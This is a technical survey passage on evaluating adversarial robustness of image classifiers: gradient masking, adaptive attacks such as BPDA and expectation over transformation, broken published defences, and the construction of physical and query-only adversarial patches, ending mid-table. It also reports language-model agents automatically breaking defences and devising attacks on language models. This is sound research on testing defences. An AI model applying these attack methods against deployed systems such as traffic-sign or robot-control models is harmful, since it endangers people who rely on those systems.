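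A reduced step count is harder to spot in a published result because it may come from a default setting. Auto-PGD in the Torchattacks library runs for 10 steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack. Under Croce and Hein's rule, a 10-step attack would take its first three steps at the full step size of $2\epsilon$, leaving only seven to refine the result. A paper that reports "Auto-PGD accuracy" from such a run has used a much weaker attack than readers would expect from the name.

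Some researchers try to save time by choosing attacks better. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, which automatically builds a suite from AutoAttack's components and is designed to reach a high success rate in few steps.

Other changes to the suite are unavoidable because the defence interferes with gradients. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a second classifier to existing robust models. This classifier compares an image's features with typical features for each class, which it computes partly from the other images in the batch. A tiny change to an image can abruptly alter these typical features, so gradients are unreliable for finding attacks. Wang therefore runs Auto-PGD on two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tries the resulting images on the real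 model. Wang then runs Square Attack directly on the real model.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, the added classifier raised the robust accuracy of four models by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Part of this gain may come from how the models were attacked. The original classifier is one of the two substitutes, so Auto-PGD attacks it directly, but it attacks the new model only through the substitutes. The new model's score is therefore probably a looser upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a gain of two points is small enough for that to matter.

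## Telling real robustness from a failed attack

Many defences, like Wang's second classifier, interfere with the gradient. A gradient attack can then fail on an image even though some allowed change would cause an error. Researchers call this gradient masking. It inflates robust accuracy, so an evaluator has to work out whether a failed attack missed such a change or whether none exists.

### How a gradient becomes useless

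*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to three causes. The first is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the model contains a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, or because rounding errors destroy the gradient. The second is randomness. If a model adds fresh noise to the input on each run, a step based on one run's gradient may not help on the next. The third is vanishing or exploding gradients, which occur in some defences that pass the image through a network many times before classifying it. If each of 20 passes shrinks the gradient tenfold, it ends up $10^{20}$ times smaller.

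Masking can also appear without any of these. Training against a one-step attack can produce it, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a fully differentiable model. According to work by Li and colleagues cited in the survey *Auto-ART* (2026), masking has also led to overestimates of the robustness of TRADES, the adversarial training variant mentioned earlier.

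### A zero gradient next to an adversarial example

The four-value linear classifier from the section on PGD shows how rounding can hide an error. It gave the image (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.5, which meant "yes", and changing each value by 0.1 lowered the score to −0.15. Now multiply all its scores by 1,000, which leaves every prediction the same. The original image scores 500, so the probability of "no" is about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer records the probability of "yes", $p_y$, as exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

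$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y) \cdot 1000\,w = 0.$$

PGD started from the unaltered image never moves, whatever the budget. But the image (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) is still within the budget of 0.1, and the classifier now gives it a score of −150, a very confident wrong answer. Random starts seldom help, because only about one in 230 points within the budget is misclassified. With the margin loss, whose gradient is $-1000\,w$, PGD finds a misclassified image in one step.

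Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that had no defence. They trained classifiers to tell marked ballot bubbles from blank ones. On one ResNet, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero for all 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles they tried. Some of their convolutional networks kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. A version of the DLR loss adapted to two classes solved the problem.

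Defensive distillation, an early defence, also shrank the gradients. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) reports that it made them $10^{30}$ times smaller and cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. Gradients that small can stop an attack even if adversarial examples still exist.

### Five checks on an attack

Most signs of masking show up in results that a careful evaluation already includes. A reviewer can check them in this order:

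1. **Raise the budget until every image is allowed.** Accuracy should reach zero. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so a deterministic model can get at most 10% right on a balanced ten-class test. At a budget of 1, the attacker can substitute any picture. Any accuracy that remains is due to the attack failing.
2. **Compare PGD with the one-step attack.** PGD should leave lower accuracy. If it doesn't, it is probably getting stuck.
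3. **Compare white-box attacks with black-box ones.** An attacker who knows the whole model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. If Square Attack wins clearly, the gradients are misleading. Small reversals do occur, such as the two-point one on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model. Random sampling is a cruder version of this check. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the budget, which should not turn up errors that PGD missed.
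4. **Run many more steps.** Accuracy should hardly change. A large drop means that the first run stopped too soon. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because an attack with a zero gradient also produces one.
5. **Try images made on another model.** These transferred attacks should do worse than a direct attack. If they do better, the model has adversarial examples that the direct attack could not find.

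The fourth check can take a lot of computation. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (Tekwani and Parmar, 2022) reproduces results for a model whose accuracy fell from 91.7% after 100 attack steps to 51.5% after 1,000, 16.0% after 10,000 and 7.6% after a million.

A model can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a stricter test. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer and trains the new one so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. If the attack misses any of these examples, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

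### The checks applied to a table of results

Suppose a paper reports these invented results for a CIFAR-10 model, all on the same 1,000 images:

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% |
| One step | 8/255 | 63% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 57% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 56% |
| PGD images made on another model | 8/255 | 74% |
| Square Attack | 8/255 | 49% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 255/255 | 23% |

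The last two rows are warning signs that PGD may be missing adversarial images. It fails on 230 images even when it can change them without limit, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers accuracy by seven points more than PGD does. The other rows show no such signs. PGD beats the one-step attack, running PGD for ten times as many steps lowers accuracy by only one more point, and transferred images are the least effective attack.

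The gradients on those 230 images are probably zero or useless. If so, the attack cannot make progress on them, which would also explain why extra steps barely help. The paper should not claim 56% robust accuracy, because Square Attack has shown that the true figure is at most 49%. The next step is to count the images with zero gradients and switch to a margin loss. The PGD result at 8/255 will be informative once PGD brings accuracy to zero at 255/255.

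### Building an attack for a particular defence

When standard attacks fail these checks, the evaluator has to write an adaptive attack for the defence. The cause of the masking usually suggests what to change.

Suppose a defence first processes the image with a function $g$ that has no useful derivative, then classifies the result with an ordinary network $f$. Most such functions return something close to their input, so the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

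$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\Big|_{\,u = g(x)}.$$

The attack runs the real defence to get its output and ignores $g$ only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For example, suppose the original linear classifier, without the factor of 1,000, first rounds each value to the nearest tenth. Rounding leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. BPDA uses the weights $w$ as the gradient, and one step of 0.1 reaches the same adversarial example as before. Rounding does not change that example. If $g$ alters the image more heavily, the attacker can compute the gradient using a differentiable function that resembles $g$. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

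Against a randomised defence, the attacker runs the model $n$ times on the same image, with fresh randomness each time, and follows the average of the gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_n}{n}.$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) finds image changes that work on most random draws of a defense's transformation. When gradients vanish or explode in a long cleaning process, Athalye and colleagues search only among images that the process would leave unchanged, so the attack needs no gradient through it.

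An attack with good gradients can still fail if it optimises the wrong objective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this problem with attacks on *The Odds are Odd*, a defence that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. The defence detects images made with PGD because they tend to have abnormally high confidence. It also detects images from attacks that minimise the change, because these lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the prediction. The defence's inventors had tried PGD with averaging over the noise, but averaging doesn't correct the excessive confidence.

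Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to match its class scores. The attacked images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with a published detection rate of 71.4%. When they also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

### What happened to published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks reduced four of these to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the papers added. The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% against perturbations limited to about half the size.

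By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they studied. Many of the papers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Most of the 13 defences added no robustness, and breaking them required only known techniques. The last step of one defence computed $\log(\exp(y))$, which should return $y$ but makes the gradients unstable. Another defence misclassified ordinary test images 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

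One of the 13 was Xiao and colleagues' defence, which keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the loss jump. Square Attack was the only part of AutoAttack that exposed the defence's weakness. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to each image. This lowered accuracy from a published 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone does far better than 0.16%, so adding the defence made the model less robust.

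### Defences that have failed since 2024

A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It claimed high robustness without adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran the planted-example test on the original evaluation, and it passed only 60% of the time. They then trained the defence with its official code and built an attack in stages, measuring accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 on 100 images from each dataset:

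| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also using a simpler way to combine predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defence combines predictions with a sorting rule that masks the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a plain average, attacked the resulting model, and tested the attack images on the real defence. This produced the biggest drop on CIFAR-10, a fall of 50 points to 11% accuracy. With 100 images, the sampling error at that accuracy is about three points, far too small to explain the drop.

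The defence's inventors had also pointed out that attacks with large perturbations on their model produced images resembling the target class, as they do for many robust models. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can have such interpretable gradients without being robust.

The first version of this re-evaluation had its own bug. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate script to compare them with the original images and test them on the unmodified defence.

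Other recent failures also came from faulty gradients or code. According to its title, a 2024 paper by Carlini, listed in gwern.net's *‘adversarial examples’ directory*, breaks a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code. *Auto-ART* cites a finding by Kassis and colleagues that defences which clean images with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) can give attackers incorrect gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One did well against attacks that computed gradients through it but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy, so it may have some real robustness.

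### Checking a new claim

Zhang and colleagues note that "Ensemble everything everywhere" mostly combines ideas that had already failed in earlier defences. They say that every empirical defence of this kind except adversarial training has eventually failed. Claims of high robustness without adversarial training therefore need particularly strong evidence.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, with 86.81% clean accuracy. Their network contains artificial oscillators, units that start in random states and repeatedly adjust to their neighbours. Two checks are consistent with real robustness. Accuracy is 81.81% under Square Attack, well above the white-box figure, and raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 100 lowers accuracy only from 76.51% to 76.10%.

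However, the AutoAttack result fails the transfer check, because PGD images made on a separate ResNet-50 lower accuracy six points further, to 70.59%. The direct attack missed errors that these transferred images caused, even though it had access to the whole model. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

The network's design is also suspicious, because it combines random starting states with repeated updates. Doubling the dimension of the oscillators raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that robustness exists only in a narrow range of settings, but it could also mean that the gradients are masked only in that range. An evaluator could fix the starting states, average over more than the 20 draws they used, and test at a very large budget. Until these tests are done,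 70.59% is the better upper bound, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

### Can AI agents break defences?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by giving language-model agents 75 defences to break, 51 from real research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

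In that first version, the best agent on the research code was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. The one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. The agent never correctly fixed an attack whose gradient pointed in a useless direction. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

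In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The highest achievable rate on real defences may be well below 100%, since some of them may really keep more than half their clean accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues' model does. The team also warns against treating a successful attack as conclusive evidence against a defence, because their copies of the defences sometimes used simplified code or poor settings.

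These results date from 2025 and probably understate what AI agents can do now, because agents have improved a great deal since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum test for new defences. Cost is no obstacle for image classifiers, since even in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

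## Making an adversarial patch

To write a patch attack as a formula, let $m$ be a mask, a list with a 1 for every colour value that the patch covers and a 0 for every other value, and let $p$ hold the colours of the patch. The attacked image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p, \qquad p \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The original pixels under the patch disappear, so it makes no difference how far the new colours are from the old ones, as long as they are valid colours. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, described their patches with a mask of this kind, and later papers use the same formula. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes an in-between case, which adds noise inside a mask without replacing the pixels there. That is closer to a norm-bounded attack on part of the image.

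An untargeted attacker looks for the mask and colours that make the loss largest:

$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; p \in [0,1]^d} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of allowed masks, such as every 32×32 square that fits inside the image. A 224×224 image contains 193×193 = 37,249 such squares.

### How PGD changes

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, adapted PGD to this problem. With the same check for errors as in ordinary PGD, the procedure for one image is:

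1. Choose a starting position, fill the patch with random colours and paste it onto the image.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss and multiply it by the mask, which sets it to zero everywhere outside the patch.
3. Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m \odot g)$ to the patch.
4. Clip every colour in the patch to between 0 and 1.
5. Try moving the patch by a few pixels, and keep the move that raises the loss most, if any does.
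6. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, then restart with a new position and new colours.

A patch attack has no $\epsilon$ to enforce, so clipping each colour value to its valid range replaces the projection. The signed step suits patches, as it does an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because each colour value has its own limits.

Step size needs more care in a patch attack than in a norm-bounded one. Under a budget of 8/255, a colour value can cross its allowed range in eight steps of 2/255, but in a patch it needs 128 such steps to go from black to white.

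### A one-pixel patch on the linear classifier

The four-value linear classifier from the section on PGD had weights (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and gave the image (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.5, which meant "yes". Suppose an attacker may replace one of the four pixels with any value from 0 to 1. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker sets the chosen pixel to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if its weight is negative.

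| Pixel | Weight | Old value | New value | Drop in score | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Replacing pixel 1 or 3 flips the answer. No value of pixel 2 or 4 can flip it, so an attacker who tried only those positions would wrongly conclude that the classifier withstands one-pixel patches. The patch's content matters too, since turning pixel 1 white instead of black raises the score by 1.2.

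The best position also depends on the image. If pixel 1 had started at 0.1, blackening it would have lowered the score by only 0.3, and pixel 3 would have been the better choice.

### One image or many

The procedure above makes an image-specific patch, with colours and a position chosen for a single picture. A universal patch is meant to work on many pictures, including ones the attacker has never seen. Universal patches are usually targeted, so that every picture receives the same wrong label.

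A universal patch can never do better on average than a separate patch for each image. Writing $L(x,p)$ for the loss on image $x$ with patch $p$,

$$\max_p \, \mathbb{E}_x[L(x,p)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p L(x,p)\big].$$

A universal patch has to work on every image, so robust accuracy under it is usually a looser upper bound on worst-case accuracy than robust accuracy under image-specific patches. But an attacker with a printed sticker usually cannot redesign it for each photograph, so universal patches model that attacker better.

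Image-specific patches can be fragile. Karmon and colleagues found that moving their patch by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed when they pasted it onto another picture, unless they copied a wide border of the original picture along with it.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can make a patch that keeps working when it moves by training it on many positions at once. This uses expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also works against randomised defences. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method because ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera angle changed.

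Brown and colleagues applied a version of it to patches. Let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image $x$ after the attacker has rotated and scaled the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pasted it at location $l$. For a target class $\hat{y}$, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

In practice, the attacker draws a few random images, positions, rotations and scales at each step and updates the patch using the average gradient. Gradients can pass through the rotation and scaling because each pixel of the transformed patch is a weighted sum of pixels in the original patch.

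Suppose an attacker of the linear classifier must choose one colour without knowing which of the four pixels the patch will cover. Black lowers the score by 1.8, 0.8 and 0.25 at pixels 1, 3 and 4 but raises it by 0.7 at pixel 2, an average drop of 0.54. White raises the score by 0.59 on average, so the attacker should choose black. Black's average drop is larger than the margin of 0.5, but it flips the answer at only two of the four positions because the large drop at pixel 1 raises the average. Testers should therefore measure success over many random placements rather than rely on the average loss.

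Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on changes to whole images. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class, then applied 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness change and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the target class to 96.4% of a picture's transformed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It classified a printed baseball as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

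A patch only has to work on the transformations that the attacker sampled, but Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range generally requires a larger change. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), for example, rotated its patches by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted them by up to 68 pixels from the centre. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on attacking traffic signs, attributes the lower success of printed patches to colour errors from printing and photographing, and to changes in viewpoint and lighting. It includes rotation, scaling and brightness changes among the transformations it averages over.

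The method has changed little since 2017. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses it against models that control robots, with a 50×50 patch placed at a new random position in each draw.

### The first patch experiments

Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly against five ImageNet models (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19). They also trained patches against a single model, and against four models with the fifth held back for testing. They tested each patch size by pasting the patch at random positions on 400 test images. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary, when the attacker knew the model, the patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A photograph of a real toaster was much less effective than the patches, so their effect did not come only from showing the model an object of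 the target class.

Brown and colleagues also disguised a patch by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign. Karmon and colleagues report that the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar success rate. *IAP* (2025) can make patches much less obvious by looking for a position where the model is vulnerable and large changes are hard to see, then penalising visible changes as it optimises the colours.

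The physical evidence from 2017 is more limited than the digital evidence. The printed sticker worked in the banana demonstration, but Brown and colleagues reported no success rate over many photographs. The sticker had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They advised readers to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of vertical.

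Karmon and colleagues used smaller patches, 42×42 pixels on 299×299 images, or about 2% of the area. They attacked only Inception v3 and placed the patches near the corners to avoid covering the main object. They optimized the patches to raise the target class's score and lower the score of whichever class scored highest. The table shows the share of attempts that met each of three standards of success.

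| Patch | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class ranked first | Original class no longer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, valid colours | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

"Unrestricted" means the pixel values could fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and no image file or printed sticker can reproduce such values. Only the last row meets the usual definition of an adversarial patch, so 74.1% is the figure to compare with other targeted attacks. That figure was measured on test images with the patch always in the bottom right corner. Brown and colleagues' patches had to work at random positions, rotations and scales, which probably explains part of the difference in patch size (2% versus 10% of the image).

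The success rate varied widely with the target class. With valid colours, the "baseball" patch succeeded on more than 90% of images from most original classes, while the "volcano" patch mostly succeeded on less than 25%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes defined by local texture are easier to imitate in a small square than classes defined by overall shape. A success rate measured on only one or two target classes could therefore be very high or very low, depending on which classes the tester chose.

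The two teams also disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues thought that a classifier has to find the most prominent object in a picture, and that a patch is far more prominent to it than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by using the gradient to change the whole patched image until the model stopped predicting the wrong label. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some cases the patch itself changed little. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If a patch dominates the prediction so strongly that small changes to it hardly matter, its gradient could also be small, so the test doesn't rule out Brown and colleagues' explanation.

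### Searching for the position

Early attacks fixed the patch in a corner or on the object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) points out that this implicitly assumed position mattered little. A thorough search would run PGD at every allowed position, but 100 steps at each of 37,249 positions would take 3.7 million gradient computations for one image.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first slide a plain grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then run PGD inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version tries the grey rectangle only at a short list of positions where the gradient is largest.

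On the linear classifier, a grey pixel of value 0.5 lowers the score by 0.3 at pixel 1, so the search finds the best position. But it ranks pixels 2 and 3 equally, because the grey pixel raises the score by 0.2 at each, even though a black patch at pixel 3 flips the answer and no patch at pixel 2 can. The grey rectangle measures the effect of hiding part of the image, which is only a rough guide to what an optimised patch can do there. A shortlist of the two largest gradients would have contained pixels 1 and 3, the two positions where a patch can flip the answer.

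Rao and colleagues optimise colours and position together. After each colour update, their attack tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. This needs four extra passes through the model per step, so a version that needs less compute tries only one random direction. They used 8×8 patches on 32×32 images, or 6.25% of the area, and kept the patch out of the central 10×10 pixels so that it would not hide the object. The table gives the error rates of normally trained models on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. Each attack had 33 restarts per image, and an image counted as an error if any of them succeeded.

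| Position of the patch | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Fixed near the top left corner | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| Random for each restart | 100% | 95.4% |
| Random, then moved during the attack | 100% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, position made no difference because the patch was strong enough anywhere. On traffic signs, a test at one fixed position would have given a robust accuracy of 87.5%, when the true figure was at most 1.2%. Most of the drop came from trying many random positions, and moving the patch during the attack lowered accuracy by only 3.4 more points. A tester with little time should therefore run the restarts at different positions across the image before adding a more elaborate search.

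Patch attacks can also appear to have converged when they have not. Rao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on randomly placed patches and attacked it with three restarts. Its error was 16.7% after 25 steps, 16.8% after 50 and 18.1% after 100, but 57.2% after 1,000. A tester who only doubled the steps from 25 to 50 could have wrongly concluded that the attack had converged.

### Making a patch from queries alone

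Gradients can't be used directly to decide where to move a patch, so random search is a natural alternative. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced Patch-RS, an attack that needs only the model's output scores. It starts with a patch of randomly placed coloured squares. At each step it either moves the patch or recolours a small square within it, and keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The moves and squares get smaller as the search continues, and at the end the attack refines single colour channels.

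They tested the attack on 500 ImageNet images at 224×224 pixels, with up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. A 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of the image and a 40×40 patch covers 3.2%. They compared it with Rao and colleagues' attack, run once with the real gradients and once with gradients estimated from queries.

| Attack | VGG, 20×20, any error | ResNet, 20×20, any error | VGG, 40×40, chosen class | ResNet, 40×40, chosen class |
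|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS, queries only | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Rao and colleagues, estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Rao and colleagues, real gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

For untargeted attacks on the ResNet, Patch-RS came within three points of an attack with full access to the model, and it needed a median of only 438 queries. For targeted attacks, those using real gradients did 27 to 39 points better. A query-only test with a chosen target class can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is.

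Random search can also make universal patches. Croce and colleagues scored each candidate 50×50 patch on 30 images at random positions, and drew new images and positions every 10,000 queries to avoid overfitting the patch to one batch. After 100,000 queries, the patches made VGG classify 70.8% of attacked images as the chosen class. Patches made with PGD on a ResNet and transferred to VGG succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

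Newer query-only attacks have higher reported success rates, but not always under the same limits. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) place thin coloured rectangles, typically 24×2 pixels, on the image. In their own rerun on a ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries and a nominal area of 2%, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images and Patch-RS on 92.4%. STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT, which evolves several irregular pieces at once.

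Two differences make STROKE's lead hard to interpret. Its rectangles can lie anywhere, so they do not form one connected patch. The 2% limit also applies to the average over a batch. The attack stops adding rectangles to an image once it succeeds, which keeps the average down. It can therefore cover more than 2% of a more resistant image. A fair comparison would enforce the limit on each image.

### Defences, and the two attacks side by side

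Training a classifier against small changes across the whole image gives limited protection against large changes in one area. Wu and colleagues attacked traffic-sign classifiers with simulated stickers on stop signs. The best model with ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training had less than 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks, and the best model with randomised smoothing had slightly over 60%. A model trained on their rectangle attack had over 90%. The test set had only 40 stop signs, so each sign accounted for 2.5 percentage points, but the first and last models differed by more than 40 points.

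Unlike most adversarial training, training on patches does not seem to reduce accuracy on clean images. Rao and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and patched images. On CIFAR-10, their most robust model had a clean error of 8.8%, slightly better than the normal model's 9.7%. Under the strongest patch attack, its error was 45.1%, compared with 100% for the normal model. The researchers suggest that patched images are so unlike clean ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with ordinary classification.

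Other defences use the fact that a patch occupies a single region. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) divides them into methods that find and suppress a suspicious region, without any guarantee, and methods that prove a prediction correct wherever the patch may be. *PatchCleanser*, which masks parts of the image, belongs to the second group. Neither approach works against an attack that changes every pixel, because no clean region remains.

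| | Norm-bounded attack | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| What is limited | The size of the whole change, in a chosen norm | The area, shape and allowed positions; any valid colours inside |
| Visibility | Usually faint, depending on the budget and the picture | Usually obvious, though an attacker can disguise it |
| Dependence on position | No position to choose, but the change has to line up with the image | Often strong for image-specific patches; weaker for patches trained at random positions |
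| Reuse across images | Usually computed afresh for each image | Universal patches work on many unseen images, often at the price of a larger area |
| Physical use | Harder, because the attacker has to alter a whole surface, as with the printed turtle | Easier, because a printed sticker is enough, but it has to cope with changes in angle, light and colour |
| Typical defence | Adversarial training with PGD | Adversarial training on patches, suppressing suspicious regions, or masking with a proof |

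## Testing models with ready-made patches and placement sweeps

A norm and a radius almost fully define what a norm-bounded attacker may do, but a patch test must specify the size, shape and number of patches, where they may go, whether the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and how much effort goes into the optimisation. Researchers have no common values for these settings. In *MRCert* (2026), the attack used squares 16 or 32 pixels wide on 224×224 images (0.5% or 2% of the area) and ran 150 steps from each of 80 random starts, or 12,000 steps per image. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) put one to four patches in the corners of the image, each covering 1% to 4% of it. A model's score on one of these tests does little to predict its score on the other.

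The target class can matter more than the choice of model. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, attacked a ResNet-50 with patches for 15 ImageNet classes, chosen as easy, medium and hard targets. Averaged over viewing angles, the success rate was 34% for the five easy classes and 6% for the five hard ones. Training the patches on a wide range of angles raised the rate to 52% for the easy classes but only to 7% for the hard ones.

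### ImageNet-Patch: the same ten patches for every model

Making new patches for each model is slow, and poorly chosen settings can make a model look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues therefore made ten patches that anyone can reuse. Each is a 50×50 square aimed at one class, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". They optimised each patch jointly on three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), making 5,000 passes over 20 training images. They pasted each patch onto the 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses, at random positions and angles. A tester only has to run a model on the resulting 50,000 images.

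Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models and gave detailed figures for 15, in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group. "Target class" is the share of all patched images that the model assigned to the patch's class.

| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three networks used to make the patches | 61.3% | 16.5% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 47.4% | 7.1% |
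| Adversarial training | 60.0% | 45.5% | 0.4% |
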